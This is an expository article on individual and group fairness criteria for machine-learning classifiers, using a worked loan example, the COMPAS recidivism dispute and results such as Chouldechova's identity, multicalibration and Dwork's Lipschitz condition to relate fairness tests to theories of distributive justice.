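# Individual and group fairness in machine learning classifiers, and why theories of distributive justice compare persons

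## Classifiers, decisions and the question of whom justice compares

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial, who gets a job and who qualifies for welfare. Many of these models are classifiers, which use recorded facts about each case to sort cases into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have proposed many tests of whether such a model, or the decisions people make with it, is fair. Most belong to one of two families. Group fairness criteria require some average or error rate to be equal, or high enough, across groups such as men and women. Individual fairness criteria compare persons with one another, chiefly by the rule that similar persons should get similar treatment. To justify one test over another, researchers often turn to theories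 of distributive justice, which concern who should get which benefits and burdens.

### From features to a decision

A bank has to grant or refuse a loan without knowing whether the applicant will repay it. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use this case to introduce prediction-based decisions, which depend on a fact that the decision-maker cannot yet observe. The bank knows the applicant's features, which include income, credit history, existing debts and perhaps hundreds of other entries. It does not know the true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the records of past borrowers that connect features to outcomes, and produces a rule that the bank can apply to new applicants.

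Usually that rule first yields a score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment given the features. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, compares the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, how often the outcome occurs among people who share it. A score of 0.8 therefore means that about 80 in 100 applicants with the same file would repay, without identifying which 80. The score also depends on which features the bank chose to record. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that one person can score above another on one set of features and below them on a different set.

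Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into classes. Applicants who score at or above it are classed as predicted repayers, and the rest as predicted defaulters. Where the threshold should lie depends on how much the decision-maker loses from mistakes. In a numerical example of Wilms and Heitz, a correct positive decision is worth 1 to the decision-maker, a mistaken one is worth −0.5, and a negative decision is worth 0 either way. For a lender with these stakes, approving an applicant who repays with probability p is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which is above zero when p exceeds 1/3. If a default cost the lender 4 instead, approval would be worth 5p − 4, and the threshold would rise to 0.8. The lender would then refuse applicants between 1/3 and 0.8 whom it would have approved before, even though their scores have not changed.

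The prediction is the class that the model assigns. The decision, written D, is what the lender does, with D = 1 for granting the loan and D = 0 for refusing it. The two can differ, since a loan officer may overrule the model or use information the model lacked. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) attributes unfairness to the decision, not the prediction, and warns that a decision rule that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another. Not all philosophers separate the two this sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes some who assess the scores themselves, asking whether a given score means the same thing in every group, and others who refuse to assess a model apart from its likely use. In the loan example that follows, the lender approves everyone the classifier labels a repayer, so prediction and decision coincide.

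### The four outcomes and a loan example

A yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome can turn out in four ways. In lending, a true positive is an applicant who gets a loan and would repay it. A false positive gets a loan and defaults. A false negative would have repaid but gets no loan, and a true negative gets no loan and would have defaulted. "Positive" means only the class coded as 1, not a good result. In lending, the false negative has the obvious complaint. But when a court predicts re-arrest, the usual coding makes re-arrest and detention the positive class, so the obvious complaint belongs to the false positive, who is jailed although they would not have been arrested again.

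A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that researchers or lawmakers use to define groups for a fairness test. In group A, 60 applicants would repay and 40 would default. The lender approves 54 of the 60 and 6 of the 40. In group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The lender approves 27 of the 30 and 3 of the 70.

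| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 34 | 67 | 101 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the predicted outcome. For repayment, it is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. A base rate describes the applicants, not the classifier, so it would be the same if the lender tossed a coin. The base rates alone do not explain the gap between the groups, which might reflect incomes, past treatment by lenders, or who chose to apply at this bank.

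Counts like these can be turned into error rates by dividing either by the number of people with a given true outcome or by the number who received a given decision. Dividing by true outcome gives the true positive rate, which is 90% here because the lender approved 81 of the 90 applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate, which is about 8% because it approved 9 of the 110 who would default. Dividing by decision gives the positive predictive value, which is 90% because 81 of the 90 approved applicants would repay, and the false discovery rate, which is the remaining 10%. (The 90 who would repay and the 90 who got loans are different sets of people, which overlap in 81.) Terminology varies in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, for instance, divides false positives by everyone predicted positive and calls the result the false positive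 rate, while Mitchell and colleagues and most technical work would call it the false discovery rate. The difference matters a good deal when comparing these rates between groups.

A real lender could not fill in the whole table. It can see that 81 of its 90 borrowers repaid, but it will never learn whether the 110 applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't separate the false negatives from the true negatives or compute either group's base rate from its own records. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". A model that learns only from approved borrowers may misjudge the kinds of applicants the lender used to refuse, and if the lender keeps refusing them, it will collect no evidence of the mistake. The example avoids this problem by stipulating whether each applicant would repay.

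It also stipulates that the data record repayment accurately, and real records can fall short of that too. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities in the past often borrowed and repaid through informal channels. A credit history that covers only formal banks omits those repayments, so the features are less informative for some groups than for others before anyone has chosen a model or a threshold.

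A classifier can infer a protected attribute from other features even when the attribute itself is left out. *Classification* gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a slight statistical association with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals very little, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they can predict a person's sex fairly accurately. A classifier trained without the attribute can therefore end up computing nearly the same function as one trained with it.

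### What a theory of distributive justice has to settle

The lender in the example gives something people want to some of them and not to others, so it is natural to ask whether the resulting distribution is just. To provide an answer, a theory of distributive justice must first specify what is distributed, in which pattern, and among whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* and Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* sort principles in much the same way. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) separates the pattern from the other two with particular care. In their usage, a distributive pattern such as "equal shares" leaves open both what is shared and who holds the shares.

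In the loan case, it is not obvious what is being distributed. If it is loans, then 90 applicants have received a benefit. But a loan that someone cannot repay may ruin their credit record, so approval may have left the 9 approved defaulters worse off. Wilms and Heitz allow for this by giving each of the four outcomes a value for the applicant, separate from its value for the lender. Even these values are coarse, because being refused a loan for a degree would count the same as being refused one for a holiday home. Philosophers have debated the general question of what justice should distribute, and Vallentyne lists wellbeing, resources, opportunities, capabilities (what people are effectively able to do and be) and freedom among the candidates.

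Four patterns recur in the debate. Equality requires that everyone have the same amount. Sufficiency requires that everyone have enough and gives no weight to differences above that level. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, defines priority as the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Maximin requires that the worst-off position be as good as possible. It underlies John Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

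The patterns agree in many cases, but they can differ in an example from Vallentyne. He compares a distribution in which two people have 2 units each with one in which the first has 1 and the second has 5. Equality and maximin both favour 2 and 2. Sufficiency does too if 2 units are enough and 1 is not, but if 1 unit is enough, both distributions satisfy it. Priority can favour either, depending on how much extra weight the worse off get. Suppose the moral value of a share is its square root, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Then 2 and 2 is worth about 2.8 and 1 and 5 about 3.2, which makes the unequal distribution better. With a steeper weighting, such as minus one divided by the share, the totals are −1 and −1.2, which makes the equal distribution better. Maximin always favours the distribution in which the worst off person has more, so it ranks 2 and 4 above 1 and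 900.

Equality and priority are easy to confuse because egalitarians and prioritarians often favour helping the same people. Parfit distinguishes the two views by analogy with people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody stood lower down. On the priority view, a badly off person's claim similarly depends on how low their own level is, not on how far others are above them. A pure egalitarian objects to the gap itself, which has the awkward result that 0 units each is as just as 90 units each. A plain sum gives the worse off no priority and is what a utilitarian would maximise, so Hertweck and colleagues make a slip when they describe the prioritarian pattern as maximising the sum of shares.

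Some theories have no pattern of this kind. Libertarians reject such patterns and ask whether people acquired their holdings without violating anyone's rights, while desert theorists want shares to depend on what people have done. These theories matter less here because the fairness literature has drawn mostly on equality and, more recently, on the other three patterns.

A theory of distributive justice must also specify whom it compares, and most theorists answer "persons" without further discussion. Vallentyne briefly notes that one could instead hold that justice is owed to groups, and require equality among families, among ethnic groups or between the sexes. This choice can change the verdict even if the good and the pattern stay the same. If the good is loans and the pattern is equality, then equality among the 200 applicants requires giving a loan to everyone or to no one. Equality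 between groups A and B, measured by the average number of loans per person, allows any number of refusals as long as the refusal rate is the same in both groups.

Group fairness criteria mostly require that something be equal across groups, so researchers have tended to read them as mathematical forms of egalitarianism. Hertweck and colleagues think this reading doesn't explain how theories of distributive justice bear on the criteria, since the theories are typically about individuals, with Rawls as a partial exception, while the criteria compare socio-demographic groups. They propose that group criteria test whether departures from a just distribution among persons fall unfairly on some groups. But one could also conclude that gaps between groups are not a matter of distributive justice, or that the theories were wrong to compare only persons.

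## Group fairness: comparing rates between groups

A table like the lender's yields many rates to compare between groups, so the literature contains many group fairness criteria. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common ones into three kinds. Independence criteria compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Separation criteria compare only people with the same true outcome, and sufficiency criteria compare only people who received the same prediction.

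### Five criteria applied to the loan example

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group and the vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval given that the applicant is in group A.

Statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, is the usual independence criterion. It requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, doubt that failing this test means much, because a perfect lender that approved exactly the 90 applicants who would repay would have the same approval rates. Passing may not mean much either, since a lender could pass by choosing carefully in group A and almost at random in group B, perhaps only because it has few records of B's members.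 The perfect lender example assumes that the recorded outcomes are a fair standard. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, recommend statistical parity where that assumption is doubtful because the historical data are probably prejudiced and people disagree about the right answers, and they include lending among their examples.

Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead, which looks only at people who would repay and requires that they have the same chance of a loan in each group:

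P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

These are the true positive rates, and they are 90% in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, which makes the false positive rates equal too:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender fails this test because it approves 15% of the defaulters in group A and 4.3% of those in group B. A real lender could not run either test on its own records because of selective labels.

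Predictive parity reverses the direction and asks how often approved applicants repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

These are the positive predictive values, again 90% in both groups. (The formula that Benítez-Peña and colleagues print for predictive parity has the true outcome behind the bar as well, so it can't be right.)

Calibration applies to scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the requirement that a score go with the same frequency of the outcome in every group. With S for the score:

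P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires that frequency to equal s. The loan example has no scores, but "approve" and "refuse" can be treated as a crude score with two values. Approved applicants repay equally often in both groups. Among refused applicants, 15% of those in group A would have repaid and 4.3% of those in group B, so this score is not calibrated. With a finer score, calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. If most approved applicants in one group score 0.9 and most in the other score just above the threshold, approved applicants in the second group will repay less often even though every score is accurate.

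| Criterion | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approved, among all applicants | 60% | 30% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approved, among those who would repay | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Approved, among those who would repay; among those who would default | 90%; 15% | 90%; 4.3% | No |
| Predictive parity | Would repay, among the approved | 90% | 90% | Yes |
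| Calibration of the two labels | Would repay, among the approved; among the refused | 90%; 15% | 90%; 4.3% | No |

The figures for equalized odds and calibration match only because the lender happens to make as many false positives as false negatives in each group.

### Why unequal base rates rule out some combinations

The lender did not fail equalized odds through carelessness. Once it had equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, the base rates settled the false positive rates. To see why, take a group of n people with base rate p. Of these, pn would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pn of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. Among the people it approves, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for every repayer, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of approved defaulters is therefore TPR × pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who would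 default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity with TPR written as one minus the false negative rate. In the loan example, the second factor is 1/9 and the third is 0.9 in both groups, so their product is 0.1. The first factor is 60/40 = 1.5 in group A and 30/70, or about 0.43, in group B. The false positive rates must therefore be 15% in group A and 4.3% in group B.

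To equalise the error rates, the lender has to give up one of the other equalities. Hardt and colleagues describe a way to reach equalized odds without retraining a model, by randomly changing some of its decisions at rates that differ by group. In this example, the most accurate solution leaves decisions for group A unchanged. In group B, the lender approves about 11% of the applicants it would have refused and refuses about 1% of those it would have approved. On average, it still approves 27 repayers in group B, but the number of defaulters it approves rises from 3 to 10.5. Group B's error rates then match group A's, but its positive predictive value drops from 90% to 72%.

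The identity allows predictive parity and equalized odds to hold together without perfect accuracy if nobody who gets a loan defaults, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups whatever the base rates. A very cautious lender that approved 30 of the 60 repayers in group A, 15 of the 30 in group B and no defaulters would satisfy both criteria while wrongly refusing 45 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore slightly overstates the result when it makes perfect accuracy the only exception.

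Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem for scores, which does not leave this room. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction s of the people with score s truly have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who truly have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
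- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of those without it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. In each group, px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x is below 1, this gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y is 0, and the score is a perfect prediction.

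Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool, which courts were using, was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new offence within two years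 that led to a jail booking as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a prediction of it. A false positive is a defendant who scored above 4 but was not booked for a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
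| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black ones to get a low-risk label. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the predictive values show. Its earlier validation study had found that the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly by risk 69% of the time among white defendants and 67% among black defendants. Other critics of ProPublica's report found that COMPAS was also calibrated. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica attributed the disagreement to differing perspectives. It said that judges, who are the customers, want to know how far they can rely on a label, while defendants want to know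 how likely the tool is to wrongly label them future criminals.

Both sides had their figures right, and ProPublica's counts fit the identity. For black defendants, 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 gives a false positive rate of 45%, and for white defendants, 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 gives 23%. The base rates explain only part of this gap. If white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants, with the other two factors unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the true positive rate, since COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Chouldechova's result implies that a tool with equal predictive values had to have some imbalance in its error rates here, but not that the imbalance had to be this large or that both kinds of error had to disadvantage black defendants.

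The base rates are open to question because they count bookings, and people can commit crimes without being caught. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this error changes the predictive values, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and others among the people with a given label. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds.

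Philosophers have since defended both sides, and some have proposed other measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule "treat like cases alike" fits either position, depending on whether defendants are alike when they have the same score or when they later behave the same way. Hedden accepts only calibration within groups as a requirement of fairness. Babic and Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because they think a difference suggests less care for one of the groups. The hypothetical lender does well by this measure, with a ratio of 1 in both groups. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants.

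### Groups within groups

Comparing black with white defendants, or women with men, can miss unfairness to people who belong to two of these groups at once. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A classifier approves all black men and all white women, and nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies statistical parity for both, but it refuses every black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data.

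It is natural to respond by testing the combinations too, but their number grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are 262,144 ways to combine all of them. Nor can one require equality for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate for the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require it only for a class of subgroups that reasonably simple rules can define from the protected attributes. Which of these subgroups matter morally is a separate question. Let α(g) be subgroup g's share of the population, and β(g) the difference between its approval rate and everyone's. Their version of statistical parity is

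α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every subgroup g in the class

where γ is a tolerance that someone has to choose. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so the product is 0.125. A parallel version for false positive rates counts only subgroup members whose true outcome is negative. Multiplying by α(g) keeps the test from reacting to chance differences in tiny samples. It also makes the protection weak for small minorities. With γ at 0.01, a classifier could refuse every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still pass.

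Even checking a classifier against this standard is hard. If a classifier treats some subgroup differently, then knowing who belongs to that subgroup helps to predict its decisions. Looking for an unfairly treated subgroup is therefore a learning problem, and Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to one known to be intractable in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often work on such problems anyway. To train a classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which an auditor repeatedly looks for the worst-treated subgroup and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. This method, applied to a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, produced classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and with error rates low enough to be useful.

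Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, do something similar for calibration. They worry about a lender that makes no effort to distinguish between members of a disadvantaged group. In the loan example, the lender could give everyone in group B a score of 0.3, which is calibrated because 30% of them would repay. But with an approval threshold of 1/3, it would refuse all of group B, including the 30 people who would repay. Multicalibration prevents this where the data allow it. It requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every set in a given collection, which can include any sufficiently large set that a certain kind of simple computation can pick out, such as one defined by a combination of four attributes. If some combination of income and credit history identifies the reliable borrowers in group B, their scores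 have to reflect it. The sets may overlap and need not involve protected attributes.

Multicalibration is as hard to achieve in the worst case as the audits of Kearns and colleagues. Its advantage over most group criteria is that it doesn't require giving up accuracy, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. It also partly answers Hu's complaint, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a score calibrated for black and white people, say, won't be calibrated for all the other groups they belong to unless it is perfect. The answer is partial because multicalibration covers many more groups, but only those in the chosen collection.

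Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't try to equalise error rates, and they defend this with an example about rain forecasts. A year ahead, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could ask. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's sunny days. She is right, and the difference violates balance, but the complaint seems unreasonable because nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance. The argument is less convincing when the predictions are about people, because a lender could often have told two applicants apart if it had recorded something else about them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also say explicitly that they are not trying to correct biases already in the data.

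### Levelling down

Most of the criteria so far require rates to be equal without saying how high they should be. The lender would satisfy statistical parity if it approved 60% of each group, or 30%, or nobody.

Suppose the classifier can use only its two labels. It can equalize approval rates at 30% by withdrawing 30 of its 60 approvals in group A at random. On average, 27 people who would have repaid lose their loans, along with 3 who would have defaulted, and nobody in group B gains anything. It can instead equalize the rates at 60% by approving 30 of the 70 people it refused in group B, of whom about 1 would repay and 29 would default. The first option adds 24 mistakes (27 new false negatives, minus 3 false positives avoided) and the second adds about 27. A search for the most accurate classifier with equal approval rates would therefore withdraw loans from group A.

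The lender may not want that. If a good loan is worth 1 to it and a default costs 0.5, the first option costs it 25.5 and the second about 13. If a default costs 4, the first is far cheaper. The second option is not clearly good for group B either, since 29 of its members would take on debts they cannot repay. It may be better to look for information that separates good risks from bad ones in group B, or to change the terms of the loans.

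Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean making one group worse off without benefiting the other. A lender with a fixed budget that moves 15 loans from group A to group B is not levelling down, because group B benefits. Their main example is an imagined system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can relabel some of the less certain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. A gap may remain when relabelling more Black patients would cause too many false alarms. The developers could still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but more white patients would then go undiagnosed and Black patients would be no better off.

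Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness methods make some groups worse off as a side effect of closing gaps between them. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that keeps the gap small enough. Changing the classifier's least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such decisions. Raising only the disadvantaged group's results would mean changing more certain decisions, and so making more mistakes. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on Adult, a standard dataset. When they required equal selection rates or equal true positive rates, the results for women went up and those for men went down. When they required equal true negative rates, the women's results fell. A toolkit from IBM, applied to German credit data, again raised the women's results and lowered the men's. They also cite a study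 of image classifiers in which most fairness methods made true positive rates more equal by lowering the average for every group. Researchers commonly report only the difference between groups, so such losses are easy to overlook.

These experiments show that the better-off group lost. Whether its loss benefited anyone else depends on the use. In cancer screening it did not, unless scans are scarce, because one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another. Pure egalitarians face the same philosophical objection when they rank everyone having 0 units as equal to everyone having 90. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) makes this connection, and adds that the obvious remedy, collecting better data, may not be enough where the inequality is in society and not only in the records.

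Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some exceptions. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A developer might similarly hold back a good model for one group to press a company to improve it for the others. This would be a deliberate and temporary choice, which is not the case when software minimises a difference between groups.

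### Minimum rates and the worst-off group

They propose minimum rate constraints, which require that some rate, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate, reach a given level in every group. Lowering one group's rate does not by itself help satisfy such a constraint. If the lender had to approve at least 45% of each group, it would have to approve 15 more people in group B and could leave group A as it is. This is close to the sufficiency view of distributive justice, applied to groups instead of persons.

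Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult data by giving each group its own threshold. As they raised the required selection rate, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. They also compared ordinary statistical parity with two ways of levelling up. One raised the women's rate to match the men's. The other raised it only to where ordinary parity would have put it, and left the men's rate unchanged. Of the three, only ordinary parity made the classifier less accurate for men. But for a given degree of equality, levelling up usually lowers overall accuracy more than ordinary parity does. In medicine this means more false alarms for the disadvantaged group, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want extra resources to follow them up. Somebody also has to decide how high the minimum rate should be, which they regard as an advantage because it forces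 a discussion of how much harm is acceptable.

Minimax group fairness avoids the need to choose a floor. It selects the model whose largest group error rate is as small as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows that no group does worse under such a model than under one that equalises error rates. If an equal-error model has an error rate of e in every group, the minimax model's largest error rate cannot be higher than e. One way to build the best equal-error model is to take a minimax model and add mistakes for every group whose error rate is below the largest. In the loan example, the lender makes mistakes about 12% of group A and 6% of group B. If it can't reduce the 12%, equalising error rates would mean six more mistakes about group B, while minimax would allow the gap.

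With more than two groups, several models may do equally well for the group with the highest error but differ a lot for the rest. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore proposes choosing, from the models that minimise the highest group error, those that minimise the second highest, then the third, and so on.

This resembles Rawls's concern for the least advantaged, but a group's error rate is a poor guide to who that is. In the loan example, group A has the most errors, even though it gets twice as many loans and has twice as many members who can repay them. A minimax lender would work on its predictions for group A first. Mittelstadt and colleagues had a similar problem, because women were the better-off group in their test of true negative rates and the worse-off group in their other tests. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* suggests comparing what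 a decision is worth to the people it affects instead of comparing error rates. Even then, a group's figure is an average over its members, so group B could have a good average while some of its applicants are refused loans they would have repaid.

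## Individual fairness: treating similar persons similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples in which statistical parity holds but the outcome is plainly unfair to someone. In one, called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a company that wants an excuse to turn a minority away picks unqualified members of it, in the proportion parity requires, and later cites their poor results. In a milder hiring case from the same paper, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy its auditors but takes no care to invite the strongest ones.

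The other two examples involve less malice. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that doesn't know this and recruits from economics courses may hire equal shares of both groups, but because it ignores group membership, it will get the majority's best candidates and the minority's weaker ones. An advertiser can also show an advertisement to equal shares of both groups but choose minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are not, so that most of the people who respond belong to the minority.

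### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues propose a rule that compares persons directly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of persons x and y

The classifier, M, takes a person and returns the probability of each possible decision, such as a 70% chance of a loan. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest version of D is the difference between their approval probabilities. The similarity metric, d, measures how different two people are for the task at hand, here from 0 (exactly alike) to 1 (as unlike as possible). Under the rule, two applicants' chances of a loan can differ by no more than d. The rule is usually called the Lipschitz condition, because mathematicians call a function with this kind of limit on how fast it changes "Lipschitz".

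Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision. They don't trust the company that makes the decisions to choose it, so they imagine that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The company keeps its own aims, which it expresses as a loss function that measures how much it loses by making a given decision about a given person. It then looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss among those that obey the rule. There is always at least one such classifier, because giving everyone the same chances satisfies the rule.

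This search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are each person's chances, the average loss is a weighted sum of those chances, and each pair of persons adds a limit on how much their chances can differ. The 200 loan applicants would form 19,900 pairs.

Suppose the metric is the difference between two applicants' scores, so that applicants with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are 0.02 apart. A hard cut-off at 0.60 rejects the first and approves the second. Their chances of a loan then differ by 1, which is fifty times what the rule allows. A lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score satisfies the rule, because their chances are 59% and 61%, a difference of 0.02.

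The lender would prefer a more profitable lottery if there is one. If a default costs it 1.5 for every 1 that a good loan earns, approving an applicant with score p is worth 2.5p − 1.5 on average, and 0.60 is the break-even point. With one very good applicant and one very poor one added to the pool, the linear program has this solution:

| Score | Worth of approval to the lender | Chance under a cut-off at 0.60 | Best chance under the rule |
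|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.61 | 0.025 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.59 | −0.025 | 0% | 39% |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected profit | | 0.775 | 0.526 |

The lender loses about a third of its profit, and the best applicant now has a 30% chance of refusal, because the metric puts that applicant only 0.70 away from the worst one. If the metric instead counted any gap of 0.1 or more as the maximum distance of 1, the lender could always approve the applicant at 0.90 and always refuse the one at 0.20, and would need a lottery only for the two in the middle. The choice of scale can therefore greatly change applicants' chances of approval, even after everyone has agreed on which features count.

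Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that where features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy individual fairness are those that treat everyone the same. Suppose applicants can have any score from 0.20 to 0.90, and the lender refuses the lowest and approves the highest. If we move up from the lowest score in steps of 0.001, the decision must change from no to yes at some step. The applicants on either side of that step are 0.001 apart, but their treatment differs by 1. Multiplying every distance by a constant, as many later papers do, doesn't help, because the steps can always be made smaller. The argument works in any connected feature space, meaning roughly one in which small steps through possible cases lead from any case to any other. A real pool of applicants has gaps, and a cut-off might satisfy the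 condition if it fell in a wide enough one, but the lender's policy must also cover future applicants, whose scores may fall in that gap.

So the rule forces most lenders to use lotteries, which has its own problems. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, reports an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a similar principle in law would forbid a minimum driving age. People often accept such sharp limits because they are predictable and easy to apply. A lottery also equalises only the chances, so one of two nearly identical applicants may get a loan while the other gets nothing.

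### When the rule produces parity between groups

Dwork and colleagues also worked out when the rule guarantees statistical parity, which depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a heap of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves, as measured by d. If d is a metric that never exceeds 1, the earthmover distance between two groups equals the largest gap in approval rates that a classifier obeying the rule can produce between them.

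An example shows why the gap can't be larger. Suppose every member of group B has a counterpart in group A whose score is 0.05 higher. Within each pair, the chances of approval differ by at most 5 percentage points, so the two groups' average chances also differ by at most 5 points. Dwork and colleagues use the theory of linear programs to prove that some classifier always reaches the limit. In this example, a classifier that approves each person with a probability equal to their score reaches it.

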